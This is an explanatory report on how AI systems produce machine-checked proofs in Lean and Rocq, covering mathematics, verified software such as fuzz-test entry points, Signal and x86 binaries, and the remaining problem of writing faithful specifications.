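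Some gaps turn out to be mistakes. In one of Harmonic's olympiad solutions, the informal draft confused a sequence that falls at some point with one that falls at every step. The system corrected the error while writing the Lean version.

When Lean rejects a proof, its error messages help locate the problem. Harmonic's system keeps the lemmas it has proved and asks the model for new ones to replace the rest, since the original plan may have been wrong or its steps too large. ByteDance's system solved one problem from the 2022 olympiad with a budget equivalent to at most 256 complete attempts when it could revise its proofs in response to Lean's messages, but needed 8,192 without revision.

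The last step is to check that the formal statement means what the original meant. Suppose the translator had written this instead:

`∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime → n < p`

The arrow means "if … then", so the statement requires only a number *p* that is larger than *n* *if* *p* is prime. The number 4 always qualifies because it isn't prime, so it doesn't have to be larger than *n*. Lean would accept a one-line proof of this statement, but it wouldn't establish anything about primes.

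A mistranslated lemma in the middle of a proof is less dangerous, because it may waste effort but can't make Lean accept a false theorem. A reviewer therefore needs to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses. For Fermat's Last Theorem, those are the definitions of whole numbers, addition and powers. Anthropic also used a program to confirm that its statement of the theorem matched the one already in Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to review because its statement must describe 16 infinite families of groups of Lie type and 26 sporadic groups, among others.

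### Why formal proof was behind, and what changed

Models learn to write informal proofs from a vast amount of human mathematics, but people had written comparatively little in Lean. Mathlib is less than a fifth of the size of Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It also lacks many everyday facts that mathematicians take for granted, which *MathlibLemma* (2026) describes as a persistent barrier to using Lean. ByteDance's system had trouble with some American school contest problems that are fairly easy to reason about in words, because the Lean versions needed awkward arguments about counting the roots of equations.

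Better provers alone did not solve this. The Galois researcher first tried AI models built to prove individual Lean theorems, but none helped much, because proving a stated theorem was only one of five tasks. The others were working out the concepts, expressing them in Lean, breaking up large theorems, and finding out why Lean rejected something. A general programming agent could attempt all five, and by August 2026 such agents were good enough to do them with little guidance. Anthropic used a general-purpose research model for Fermat's Last Theorem, and OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra for Navier–Stokes.

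Large proofs also needed organised teams of agents. Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) helped to build. It keeps a map of all the statements and how they depend on each other, so an agent can see what to prove next and whether another agent has already proved it. The Tsinghua team found that working in parallel made its own system 4.2 times as fast.

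The kernel makes this kind of teamwork practical because agents can use each other's lemmas without rechecking the proofs. With informal proofs, an error by one agent could spread through thousands of later steps before anyone noticed. The agents on the Fermat project also reviewed each other's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones early.

Agents have also begun to write the missing libraries. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of them to turn 26 textbooks into more than 45,000 Lean definitions and theorems. Models, teams and libraries all improved over the same months, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

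### What people still have to check

Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. The Fermat project used about six billion tokens, the word fragments that models produce, which is far more than most research groups can afford. But in a smaller experiment, Anthropic researchers needed only three days and three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

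The checker itself can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a bug in Lean, since patched, could make a bogus proof look valid. Anthropic ran its own proof through two independent checkers, which reduces this risk. Outsiders can recheck a proof this way only if they have its code. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*, Google DeepMind announced a Lean-checked result on that conjecture in number theory in December 2026 but did not immediately release the Lean files.

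Checking what the statements mean is a bigger job, and it grows with the number of proofs. That same month, Google DeepMind released Formal Papers, a collection of mathematics and computer science research formalized by AI. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* puts the count at 27,939 papers. According to the notice on the front page of Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, Lean's kernel has checked the formalizations, but people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the originals. At one hour per paper, this would take an expert about 14 years of full-time work.

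Many of these proofs also depend on "megatheorems", well-known results that nobody has yet formalized in the library. The project adds them as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. If the AI has stated one wrongly, the axiom may be false, and anything can follow from a false axiom. The collection records which papers use which megatheorems, so reviewers can find them but must still compare each one with the literature. The Fermat proof avoids this problem because it assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

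AI can do some of the comparing. The project that formalized the 26 textbooks used language models to judge whether its translations were faithful, but the team at Meta lists this as a limitation in a presentation and plans to bring in Lean experts. A model that misreads a textbook when translating it may make the same mistake when judging the translation, and the kernel would not detect either error.

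## From proving theorems to proving software safe

A theorem is already a precise mathematical statement, but a program is a list of instructions for a machine. To prove something about a program, engineers must first describe the machine and the desired behaviour in mathematics. For decades people did this by hand, and a few thousand lines of code could take years of work. In October and November 2026, three projects reported using AI to do it for compiled programs in weeks.

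### How a program becomes a theorem

This loop adds up the bytes in a file. It uses the instructions of RISC-V, an openly published processor design.

```
loop:  bgeu  t0, a1, done   # if i ≥ n, leave the loop
       add   t1, a0, t0     # work out the address of byte i
       lbu   t2, 0(t1)      # read that byte
       add   a2, a2, t2     # add it to the total
       addi  t0, t0, 1      # increase i by 1
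       j     loop           # go back to the top
```

`a0`, `a1` and the rest are registers, small storage slots in the processor. `a0` holds the address where the file starts, `a1` holds the file's length *n*, and `t0` holds the counter *i*, which starts at zero.

A proof about this loop needs a formal model of the processor. The model describes the machine's state, which is the contents of its registers and memory and the position of the next instruction, and gives a rule for how each instruction changes that state. The rule for `addi t0, t0, 1`, for example, adds 1 to `t0`, leaves the other registers and memory unchanged, and moves on to the next instruction. A run of the program is then a mathematical object, a sequence of states in which each follows from the one before.

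The proof also needs a property. A useful one here is that, for every file, the program reads only bytes inside the file and eventually leaves the loop. Testing can't establish this, since there are more than 10^240 different files of just 100 bytes. A proof covers them all with a loop invariant, in this case that *i* is never greater than *n*:

- The invariant holds at the start, when *i* is 0.
- The program reads a byte only after checking that *i* is less than *n*, so the byte lies inside the file. Adding 1 to *i* then leaves it at most *n*, and the invariant still holds.
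- The quantity *n* − *i* falls by 1 on each pass and can't go below zero, so the loop ends.

None of these steps depends on the file's contents or on any particular length, but they omit a hardware detail. A 64-bit register that passes its largest value starts again from zero, so the proof must also show that the file's last address fits in a register. Proofs about machine code contain many small facts like this.

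If the programmer had made the loop stop only when *i* is greater than *n*, the loop would read one byte too many. A test might well miss this, because the byte after the file is often readable, so nothing crashes. The proof would fail at the second step, where *i* could now equal *n*.

Engineers can also model the source code that programmers write instead of the binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from it. Proofs about source code are usually shorter, but they depend on the compiler translating the code correctly. They also need a model of the programming language, but the rules of a language such as C are written in ordinary English and leave some cases undefined. Proofs about the binary avoid both problems and work whatever language the program was written in.

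### The cost when people wrote the proofs

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. Its proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The kernel has only 8,700 lines of C, and *ai could make formal verification economically viable* (2025) puts the ratio at about 23 lines of proof per line of code. CompCert, a C compiler proved to translate programs correctly, took about six person-years.

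Automatic proving helped less than its developers had hoped. Microsoft used Z3, a program that solves logical problems automatically, to catch thousands of defects. But according to slides from Lean (2026), Z3's proofs of whole programs were too brittle, because a small edit to the code could break them. Leonardo de Moura, who created Z3, started Lean in 2013 to combine automatic proving with proofs that people guide.

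*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay published on the blog A Strange Attractor in early 2026, estimated how far AI could extend this work. It combined two findings from earlier research. In a set of past projects, proof effort grew in proportion to proof length, which grew with the square of specification length. In parts of seL4, specification length grew in proportion to code size. Together, these findings suggest that proof effort grows with the square of code size, so a program ten times as long would take a hundred times as much effort.

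If a reference project with *L* lines took *P* person-years, and AI makes people *s* times as fast, then a project with *n* lines takes

*P* × (*n*/*L*)² / *s* person-years.

Setting this equal to a budget of *B* person-years and solving for *n* gives the largest program that the budget can cover:

*n* = *L* × √(*s* × *B* / *P*)

The essay took *L* (10,000 lines) and *P* (20 person-years) from seL4. It set the budget at 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the work needed to write the Linux kernel, as an upper bound on a major, sustained effort. Without AI, *n* is 10,000 × √(7,500/20), or about 194,000 lines.

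| AI speed-up | Largest program by the formula | The essay's cautious rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194,000 lines | 100,000 |
| 10 | 612,000 lines | 500,000 |
| 100 | 1.94 million lines | 1 million |

Because of the square root, people have to work a hundred times as fast to cover ten times as much code. Linux has about 40 million lines. By the formula, people would have to work about 43,000 times as fast to prove it within the same budget.

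The essay forecast a speed-up of 3 to 10 times over the next few years unless someone made a special effort to accelerate the field. It cited evidence for higher figures from mathematics contests, where AI was already around 100 times as fast as people. But contest problems are clean and well defined, and the evidence from ordinary programming was mixed. One study found that AI made programmers 56% faster, and another found that it made them 19% slower. The essay therefore recommended starting with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, such as the compression library zlib, with 55,000, and the database SQLite, with 156,000. Even with a tenfold speed-up, verifying 100,000 lines would take 200 person-years, or five years for a team of 40.

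### Turning tests into theorems

Within the year, Anthropic and the start-up Theorem had proved security properties of code from 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, and Anthropic described it in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published on 22 October.

The project avoided much of the work of writing specifications by starting from existing tests. Programmers often check a library by fuzzing, which means feeding it random or mutated inputs and watching for crashes. For each part of the library they want to check, they write a short program, called an entry point, that takes an arbitrary input and passes it to the library. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests for many open-source projects.

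A fuzz test is nearly a theorem already. A test of a function that reads image files, for instance, embodies the expectation that the function will never crash, whatever the file contains. Fuzzing checks this expectation for the inputs it happens to try. The corresponding theorem covers all of them:

*for every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally.*

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit here means one without crashes, memory-safety errors or failed assertions. An assertion is a condition that the programmer expects to hold at some point in the program, and it can make the theorem much stronger. For example, a test of a compression library might compress the input, decompress the result and assert that the output matches the original. Proving that this assertion never fails would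 prove that the library never corrupts a file of the size the proof covers.

Claude wrote proofs of such theorems for 239 entry points, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), or 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. A binary of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) reports that Claude wrote a billion lines for the same project. The lower figure fits the other numbers better, since 239 proofs of 600,000 lines each would total about 143 million. The billion may include drafts and failed attempts.

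The proof attempts also exposed bugs. If some input crashes a program, the theorem is false and can't be proved, so repeatedly getting stuck at the same instruction is a good clue to where the problem is. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, some years old, and wrote fixes for them. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of a block of memory. Attackers often exploit this kind of flaw to take control of a program.

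Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof applies to the repaired program, and installed copies still have the bug until people update them. Claude also couldn't prove some entry points. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications for these, along with the proofs for programs that needed no changes, and has invited others to check the work.

A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers, so Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. This is close to one of the projects the Strange Attractor essay proposed. By the essay's formula, verifying the full zlib library's 55,000 lines would take about 605 person-years without AI, and about 60 with a tenfold speed-up. The kernel's version may be much smaller, so the comparison is rough, but this proof was only one part of a project that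 lasted weeks.

Claude also wrote an interpreter (a program that runs code) for part of the Python language, along with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. The description itself could be wrong, so the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases. OpenNET reports that the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

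The guarantees are narrower than "123 verified libraries" suggests. They cover the functions that the 239 entry points reach, and a library may have many others. They also assume a particular computer:

- It has a RISC-V processor, while most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM chips.
- The program runs as a single thread, so it does only one thing at a time.
- The binary is static, with all its code in one file. Most programs load shared libraries when they start, which is called dynamic linking.
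- The program has a fixed amount of memory, and Linux behaves as the model describes.

The proofs are still strong evidence about the same libraries on other computers, because most of the bugs they rule out are in the source code and would appear on any processor. But they are no longer proof there, since a different compiler may introduce its own errors.

### Proving that messages stay secret

On 10 November Google DeepMind announced proofs about code from the messaging app Signal. The properties proved are much more demanding than never crashing, since an app that never crashes can still reveal everyone's messages. DeepMind's system, AlphaProof Code, uses a team of AI agents that write proofs in Lean. The work took five people four weeks.

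Signal's design already had strong mathematical support. Two phones first agree on a secret key through an exchange of messages called PQXDH, and the Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the key during the conversation. New keys come from old ones through a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, so a thief who steals today's key can't work back to yesterday's messages. This property is called forward secrecy. The phones also keep mixing in fresh secrets, so the thief soon loses access to new messages, which is called post-compromise security.

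All this concerns the design, but an error in the code can defeat a sound design. If the program skipped a digital signature check, for example, an impostor could join the key exchange, and the later steps would protect a conversation with the impostor. Google DeepMind's agents therefore had to connect the security of the design to the instructions the processor carries out. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes the result as verification "down to machine instructions".

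EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes two kinds of security proof. A symbolic proof assumes perfect encryption, so an attacker who controls the network can copy, change or invent messages but can open an encrypted message only with the right key. The proof shows that no sequence of permitted moves gives the attacker the secret. The agents used this method to prove that the initial key exchange stays secret even from an attacker with a future quantum computer.

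In a computational proof, the attacker is any program with limited computing power, and it may guess. The theorem gives an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success, assuming that basic components such as the encryption function are as hard to break as cryptographers believe. This model of the attacker is more realistic, and the agents used it for more properties: message confidentiality, sender authenticity, forward secrecy, and post-compromise security. But these proofs cover only attackers with ordinary computers. For both kinds of proof, a mathematical breakthrough against the underlying cryptography would leave the proofs valid but of little use.

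The agents worked on a small command-line test program linked to libsignal, the app's core library. The program sets up a conversation between two people and exchanges messages. The proofs don't cover the rest of the library, group chats or the app itself. They also exclude the code that generates keys, and an attacker who can predict the keys can read the messages however well the rest of the code works. Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, points out that the project did not prove that Signal has "zero bugs". The proofs do, however, apply to a binary for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design found in nearly all modern phones.

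Reports of the proof's length differ by a factor of two. Google DeepMind announced "over three million" lines of Lean. Ganglani reports six million, 日本時事新聞's *グーグル、AIで暗号アプリ「Signal」の実装を数学的に証明 4週間で600万行超* (2026) reports more than six million, and EconoTimes reports about 6.5 million, citing the research paper. The paper's figure is the most specific, and the others are consistent with it, since 6.5 million is also "over three million". Google DeepMind may have counted only part of the work in its announcement.

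The proof assumes that roughly 26,000 lines of security specifications and processor rules are correct. For deciding whether to trust the result, that number is more useful than the 6.5 million, because Lean's kernel has checked the 6.5 million lines, while a mistake in the 26,000 could make the theorem meaningless. The 26,000 lines are about three times as long as all of seL4's C code, so reviewing them properly is a substantial job.

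To test whether the specifications could detect real mistakes, the team put two old bugs back into the program. In each case the agents proved that the faulty version violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This shows that the theorems aren't so weak that any program would satisfy them. Two bugs are a small sample, though, and the team already knew about both. The agents also marked about 1% of the code for closer human review.

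### Reaching ordinary computers

Most laptops and servers have x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V processors because they have far more instructions and their programs tend to use elaborate shortcuts. On 30 October the security company Zellic and its partner V12 released what they believe is the first published proof to cover a complete run of an ordinary kind of x86 program under Linux. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the project began in mid-September and combined leading AI models with guidance from human experts.

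Much of the difficulty comes from glibc, the standard library that most Linux programs use for basic jobs such as reading input and reserving memory. Anthropic's proofs used a simpler library called musl. Before a C program starts running its own code, glibc runs around ten times as many different instructions on x86 as musl does on RISC-V. For example, the function that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions and four jumps in musl. The glibc version used on Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because its programmers optimized it to compare many characters at once.

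The proof covers the program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits, including glibc's preparations. Every run that reaches the program's own code ends in the specified way. The theorem doesn't rule out a crash during glibc's preparations, but it limits what the program could do before crashing, such as what it could print. It also assumes one particular model of processor, that Linux never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. Like Anthropic's proofs, it covers only static, single-threaded programs.

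Zellic has verified far less software than Anthropic, but its work removes one of the main doubts about Anthropic's result, which was whether the approach would work on the computers most people use. The rules for the processor and the proofs about glibc can be reused, so the next program should take less work to verify.

| Software | What the proof establishes | Work involved |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, 8,700 lines of C | The kernel meets its specification | About 20 person-years |
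| CompCert | The compiler translates correctly | About 6 person-years |
| 239 entry points in 123 libraries | The program exits normally on any input under 64 MB | A few weeks |
| Signal test program | Messages stay secret and authentic, under stated assumptions | 5 people, 4 weeks |
| x86 program with glibc | Runs that reach the program's own code end as specified | About 6 weeks |

### What became of the estimate

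The essay's expected speed-up of 3 to 10 times was far too low. The seL4 team produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that rate, Anthropic's 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. Anthropic's post names 15 contributors, and if all of them had worked full time for eight weeks, they would have spent about 2.3 person-years. Lines of proof are a poor measure of work, since AI may write long-winded proofs and seL4's specification was much more ambitious than "exits normally". But even if 99 of every 100 lines were padding, the speed-up would be nearly 80 times. This comparison counts only human time, as the essay's budget did, and leaves out the cost of computing.

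The essay also explicitly left out the effort of writing specifications. Anthropic kept this effort low by using fuzz tests and, for zlib, a published standard. Most programs have no such standard, and a fuzz test seldom captures everything a program is supposed to do. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications and models become the bottleneck.

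Nobody has yet tested the assumption that effort grows with the square of code size. Anthropic's 239 proofs concerned separate programs, most of them presumably small, so the total effort would have grown in proportion to the number of programs even if the essay is right about each one. By the essay's formula, one program of a million lines would take 200,000 person-years without AI, while a hundred independent programs of 10,000 lines each would take 2,000 in total.

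Engineers can try to get the same benefit by splitting a large program into parts and proving each one separately. But the parts depend on each other, so each proof needs an exact statement of what it may assume about the rest. If every part can affect every other, there may be almost as many of these statements as there are pairs of parts, and their number would grow roughly with the square of the number of parts. How much splitting helps therefore probably depends on how cleanly the program's designers divided it. AI may be able to redesign programs to make the divisions cleaner, but it would then have to show that the new version still does what the old one did.

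If the assumption does hold, a large speed-up helps less than it seems to. With the essay's budget, a speed-up of 1,000 would be enough to verify programs of up to about six million lines. That covers almost any library, but Linux would still be more than six times too large.

### What is within reach

By the end of 2026, AI could verify small and medium-sized programs that take an input, process it and return an output. These include libraries that read files or messages, which are valuable to verify because attackers can often choose what a program reads. The essay cites an estimate that memory-safety bugs, the main kind that Anthropic's proofs exclude, account for 70% of security vulnerabilities.

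AI can also verify code with an exact mathematical purpose. Harmonic applied its Aristotle system, which had earlier solved olympiad problems, to a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that Aristotle fixed bugs and proved that a faster version of the library was equivalent to the original. Equivalence is a convenient property to prove because the old program serves as the specification. The start-up SF-Tensor is writing a formal model of the instructions for Nvidia's graphics chips so that it can verify the programs that run on them. Keles adds that Harmonic has begun to verify hardware designs.

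Concurrent programs, which do several things at once, are harder to verify. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a counter that stands at 5. If both read the 5 before either writes its result, both will write 6, and one addition is lost. Whether this error, called a race condition, occurs depends on the exact order in which the threads take their steps. The number of possible orders grows extremely fast with the number of steps, and two threads of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways. A proof has to cover all of them, usually with an invariant, a property that stays true whichever thread moves next. According to the essay, the multicore version of seL4 remains unverified because there aren't good methods for even stating what such a system should do.

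AI can already find race conditions with formal methods, which is easier than proving that none exist. According to Tolmach and Klaus, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked the Opus 5.5 model to describe one of the company's software packages in Lean and in TLA+, a language for modelling concurrent systems. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions. But the model reasoned about a simplified description it had written of the code, and a proof about such a description doesn't cover the places where the real code differs from it.

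Nor has anyone shown that AI can verify a whole operating system or web browser. Linux has about 4,000 times as much code as seL4, and Chrome has even more, at around 50 million lines. Both are concurrent throughout and change constantly. An unverified operating system also limits what proofs about smaller programs can guarantee. Anthropic's and Zellic's theorems both assume that Linux behaves as their models describe, so an attacker who finds a flaw in Linux itself can get around either one.

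Updates add further work because they can invalidate a proof, especially one about a binary. Changing one line of source code, or even switching to a newer compiler, produces different instructions, and the old proof no longer applies. When a proof took years, the prospect of redoing it was a strong reason not to start. If an AI can repair the proof overnight, developers could update and recheck it with every release, much as they rerun their tests. The 2026 projects each verified fixed versions of their programs, so it is still unknown how well this works over years of updates.

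These results suggest that the three months allowed for producing the water plants' proofs in the invented timetable is realistic, and perhaps more than enough if the controller's program is small. But a controller is typically a concurrent program, because it reads sensors, runs pumps and responds to its operators at the same time. Its engineers would have to either wait for better methods or redesign it so that the part that limits the chlorine runs alone, in a single thread, and can override everything else.

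## What a proof about software leaves unproved

Suppose the water company's engineers redesign the controller, and an AI proves that it never lets the chlorine exceed the safe level. A controller that never adds chlorine also has this property, and it would send untreated water to every home. The kernel would accept a proof of this property for either controller. People still have to judge whether the specification states the right requirements and whether the model of the machine matches the real machine.

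### A sorting function that loses its data

A sorting function takes a list and returns the same items in order. An obvious specification is that, for any two positions *i* and *j* in the output,

*i* < *j* implies output[*i*] ≤ output[*j*]

This doesn't mention the input at all. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, since an empty list has no two positions to compare. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items, and the repair is harder than it looks. For the input [3, 1, 1], the correct output is [1, 1, 3], but most attempts at a stronger specification still permit a wrong answer:

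| Requirement, besides being in order | A wrong output it permits |
|---|---|
| None | [ ] |
| Same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Same length, and only items from the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| Same length, only items from the input, and every item present | [1, 3, 3] |
| Each value appears exactly as often as in the input | None |

The last version of the specification is right for numbers, but it may not be enough for records. A hospital that sorts patients by urgency probably wants equally urgent patients to stay in order of arrival, but this specification allows any order among them. It doesn't limit running time either. A function could meet it by trying every order until it found a sorted one, and 20 patients have about 2.4 quintillion orders.

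Experts miss such gaps too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification for a function that finds the items two lists have in common. It required every returned item to be in both lists and no item to appear twice. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but an automated check later found that a function could meet it by always returning an empty list.

### Rules for every program and rules for one

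Engineers can require that a program never crash or misuse memory without knowing what the program is for. That is why Anthropic could turn 239 existing fuzz tests into theorems so quickly. But such checks cover only properties that apply to all programs, and most bugs don't cause a crash, according to lecture slides from the New Jersey Institute of Technology.

The hospital's records system could run for years without crashing and still show every record to everyone, so it needs a rule about who may open them. If only a patient's own doctor may open the record, the doctor on duty at night can't read it in an emergency, but if any doctor may open any record, staff can look up their neighbours. The hospital has to choose a rule before anyone can prove that the software follows it.

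Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. If memory-safety bugs make up 70% of security vulnerabilities, as estimated, then easy properties such as memory safety cover most of the problem, and logic bugs account for at most 30% of vulnerabilities.

However, the 70% figure describes software written mainly in C and C++, which let a program misuse memory. Rust prevents most of these errors, so logic bugs make up a much larger share of the flaws in a Rust program. *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* (Drescher, 2026) notes that attention is already shifting to logic bugs as memory-safe languages spread. One figure therefore cannot cover all programs, and the share of flaws that proofs of the easy properties can remove should fall as developers replace old C code.

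### What the model of the machine leaves out

Proofs about source code assume that the compiler is correct, and in December 2026 Anthropic reported a case where it wasn't. Rust is meant to guarantee that code written in its "safe" subset never touches invalid memory. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal 2026) reports that Claude tried to prove this guarantee and instead found dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads memory after releasing it, because of a flaw that had been in the compiler for more than seven years. A proof that relied on the guarantee would have missed the bad read, while a proof about the binary would have failed there.

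Proofs about binaries still depend on models of the processor and of Linux, and Keles argues that both models need checking too. A processor model typically gives the result of each instruction but not the time it takes, so a proof that relies on it can't rule out an attacker who works out a secret key by timing the program. Linux itself also has flaws, and Faisal reports that Claude found more than 100 in its eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel.

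The proof checker is becoming less of a worry. In Lorica's (2026) interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says people can now recheck Lean proofs with two checkers that are themselves verified.

The model needs the most care when an AI writes it from the source code. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to model etcd, a database that stores copies of its data on several computers and keeps them consistent using a published method called Raft. Claude returned essentially the model printed in the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

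Tolmach and Klaus prefer to have a program translate the code by set rules, because correcting one rule corrects every translation that uses it. Engineers can also run the model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. The testing company Antithesis used AI to model two Raft libraries, one of them etcd's. Its *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) introduces trace validation, which means recording what the real software does and checking that the model allows each step. Both checks can expose a bad model, but neither can prove that a model is right.

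### Errors in specifications that people wrote

Engineers can test a specification by breaking the program on purpose, as Google DeepMind did with its Signal proofs. For example, if an engineer deletes the line that copies the items in a sorting function and the verifier still accepts the program, the specification probably doesn't require the output to contain the input items.

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) automated this for Dafny, making small changes to 794 real programs to produce more than 118,000 altered versions. Some alterations are harmless, so a person has to look at the versions that still pass verification. The team examined 284 of these and found five weak specifications, or about one for every 241 lines of code. That is a lot for programs that people cared enough to verify. *MutDafny* also describes an earlier study that found 16 faults in three verified distributed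 systems, some caused by wrong or incomplete specifications.

Even the specifications that researchers use as answer keys contain mistakes. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) screened 762 reference specifications for Rust programs, picked out 61 for review, and labelled 36 of them, nearly 5% of the total, as probably defective.

### How well AI writes them

The fairest test so far uses programming contest problems, which define exactly which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to turn 581 such problems into specifications for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. The researchers then ran each specification on the contest's official tests and on "hacks", inputs that competitors had devised to break each other's solutions. A faithful specification must accept every valid input and correct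 output and reject all others.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models scored 51.1–57.8%, and open models scored at most 25.5%. The agents often failed on problems for which they could write a correct program. Some specifications left out assumptions about the input, some accepted wrong answers, and some rejected right ones. Tests can't cover every case, so the true share of correct specifications may be lower than these figures.

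Other studies compared how often a tool accepted the AI's work with how often the work meant the right thing. Tolmach and Klaus report the results for system models and for Lean statements, and Wang and colleagues those for Rust:

| Task | Accepted by the tool | Judged to have the right meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Models of real distributed systems | Nearly 100% (syntax only) | About 46% |
| Graduate-level mathematics in Lean | 89.5% | 60.5% |
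| Specifications for Rust programs, with proofs | 100% (the study's starting point) | 42.3% |

The 42.3% is the share of verified programs whose specifications passed three further checks without a warning. The true share of good specifications is probably higher, because a warning often meant only that Verus had failed to prove the specification equivalent to the reference. But some specifications were clearly wrong. One task was to return the shortest list in a collection. The AI's specification required the result to be as short as the shortest list but didn't require it to come from the collection, so given [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9].

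AI can also make a specification meaningless by assuming something impossible. *FaithformBench* (Cornish and colleagues, 2026) gave translators deliberately false steps to see whether the formal versions stayed false. One step claimed that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51, though the answer is 45. A specialised translator declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so Lean will accept any conclusion from that assumption. All the specialised translators often silently "corrected" errors this way, while general-purpose models did so much less often.

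Old software brings a further danger, because an AI that infers the specification from the code may copy the code's faults into it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that AI wrote for faulty programs. Among the specifications that would have let the faulty program pass, over half did so because the AI had written the program's fault into them. This was true of all three models tested, and the share was 82% with GPT-5.5. Dalrymple and colleagues' AI engineer would have to avoid this mistake, because it infers what old code was meant to do and rewrites it.

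### Knowing the rule and finding the bug

Anthropic's December tests come close to measuring how much of the difficulty of finding a logic bug lies in knowing the rule it violates. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the set-up. The team chose 21 known logic bugs, nine of them in the database SQLite and most of the rest in an image library, and gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each repair. To score, the model had to produce an input on which the old and repaired versions behaved differently. In half of the trials it had to work out the violated rule, and in the others the team supplied it.

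| Method | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found when given the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code as an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Attempting an informal proof that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution, which explores a program's paths with a logic solver | 0 | 13, of which the solver's engine confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 | 1 |

Attempting a proof with the rule exposed all 21 bugs, while the same method without the rule missed 13 of them. This somewhat exaggerates the value of a specification, because the team supplied the very rule that the program broke, a strong hint about where to look. An engineer who writes a specification before anyone knows of a bug has to think of all the rules that matter.

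AI is getting better at inferring the rules, though. When the models were given only the code and no rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five, Mythos 5 found 11, and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Mythos 5.2 came out in November 2026, 14 months after Sonnet 4.5. Attackers can use the same skill without having to write the rule down.

### Whether specification is now the bottleneck

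Tolmach and Klaus, who work at the verification company Runtime Verification, think easier proofs don't replace the work of specifying what software should do. Their example is a queue that several threads share. Before anyone can prove that it works, someone has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations another thread can interrupt. In their view, the years that experts spent on seL4's specification were the point of the project.

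Keles adds that the old safeguards depended on proofs being scarce. When a proof took years, other researchers studied it closely and built on it, and they still found bugs in seL4 and CompCert. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, far more than experts can review. Keles wants people to say which properties of a program they have verified instead of calling it "formally verified". Keles also doubts that some software, such as a user interface, has a single definition of correct.

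According to Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, the difficulty is that only the user knows what they meant. "Remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4], and no program can determine which without the user's input.

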